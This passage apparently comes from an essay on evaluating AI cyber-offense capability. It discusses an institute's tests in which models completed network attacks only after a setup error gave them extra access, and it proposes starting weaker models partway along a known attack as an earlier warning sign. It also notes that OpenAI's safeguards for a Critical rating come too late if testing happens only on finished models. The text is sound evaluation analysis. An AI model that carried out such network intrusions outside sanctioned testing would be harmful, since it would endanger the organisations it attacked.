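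A better test would measure how close a failing model is to success. The institute's successful runs began with more access to the network than intended because of a setup error. Testers could give such a head start on purpose, as van Adrichem and colleagues suggest for agents, and start weaker models at several points along a known successful attack. If a model can finish from halfway but not from the beginning, the team has a warning that counting only complete successes would not provide. This could let developers anticipate a skill with a w close to 1, although nobody has shown that it would have done so here.

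The successful runs also faced no active defenders, so they don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company. The institute nevertheless said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, that rating calls for safeguards during development, so a test on the finished model would come too late to trigger them.
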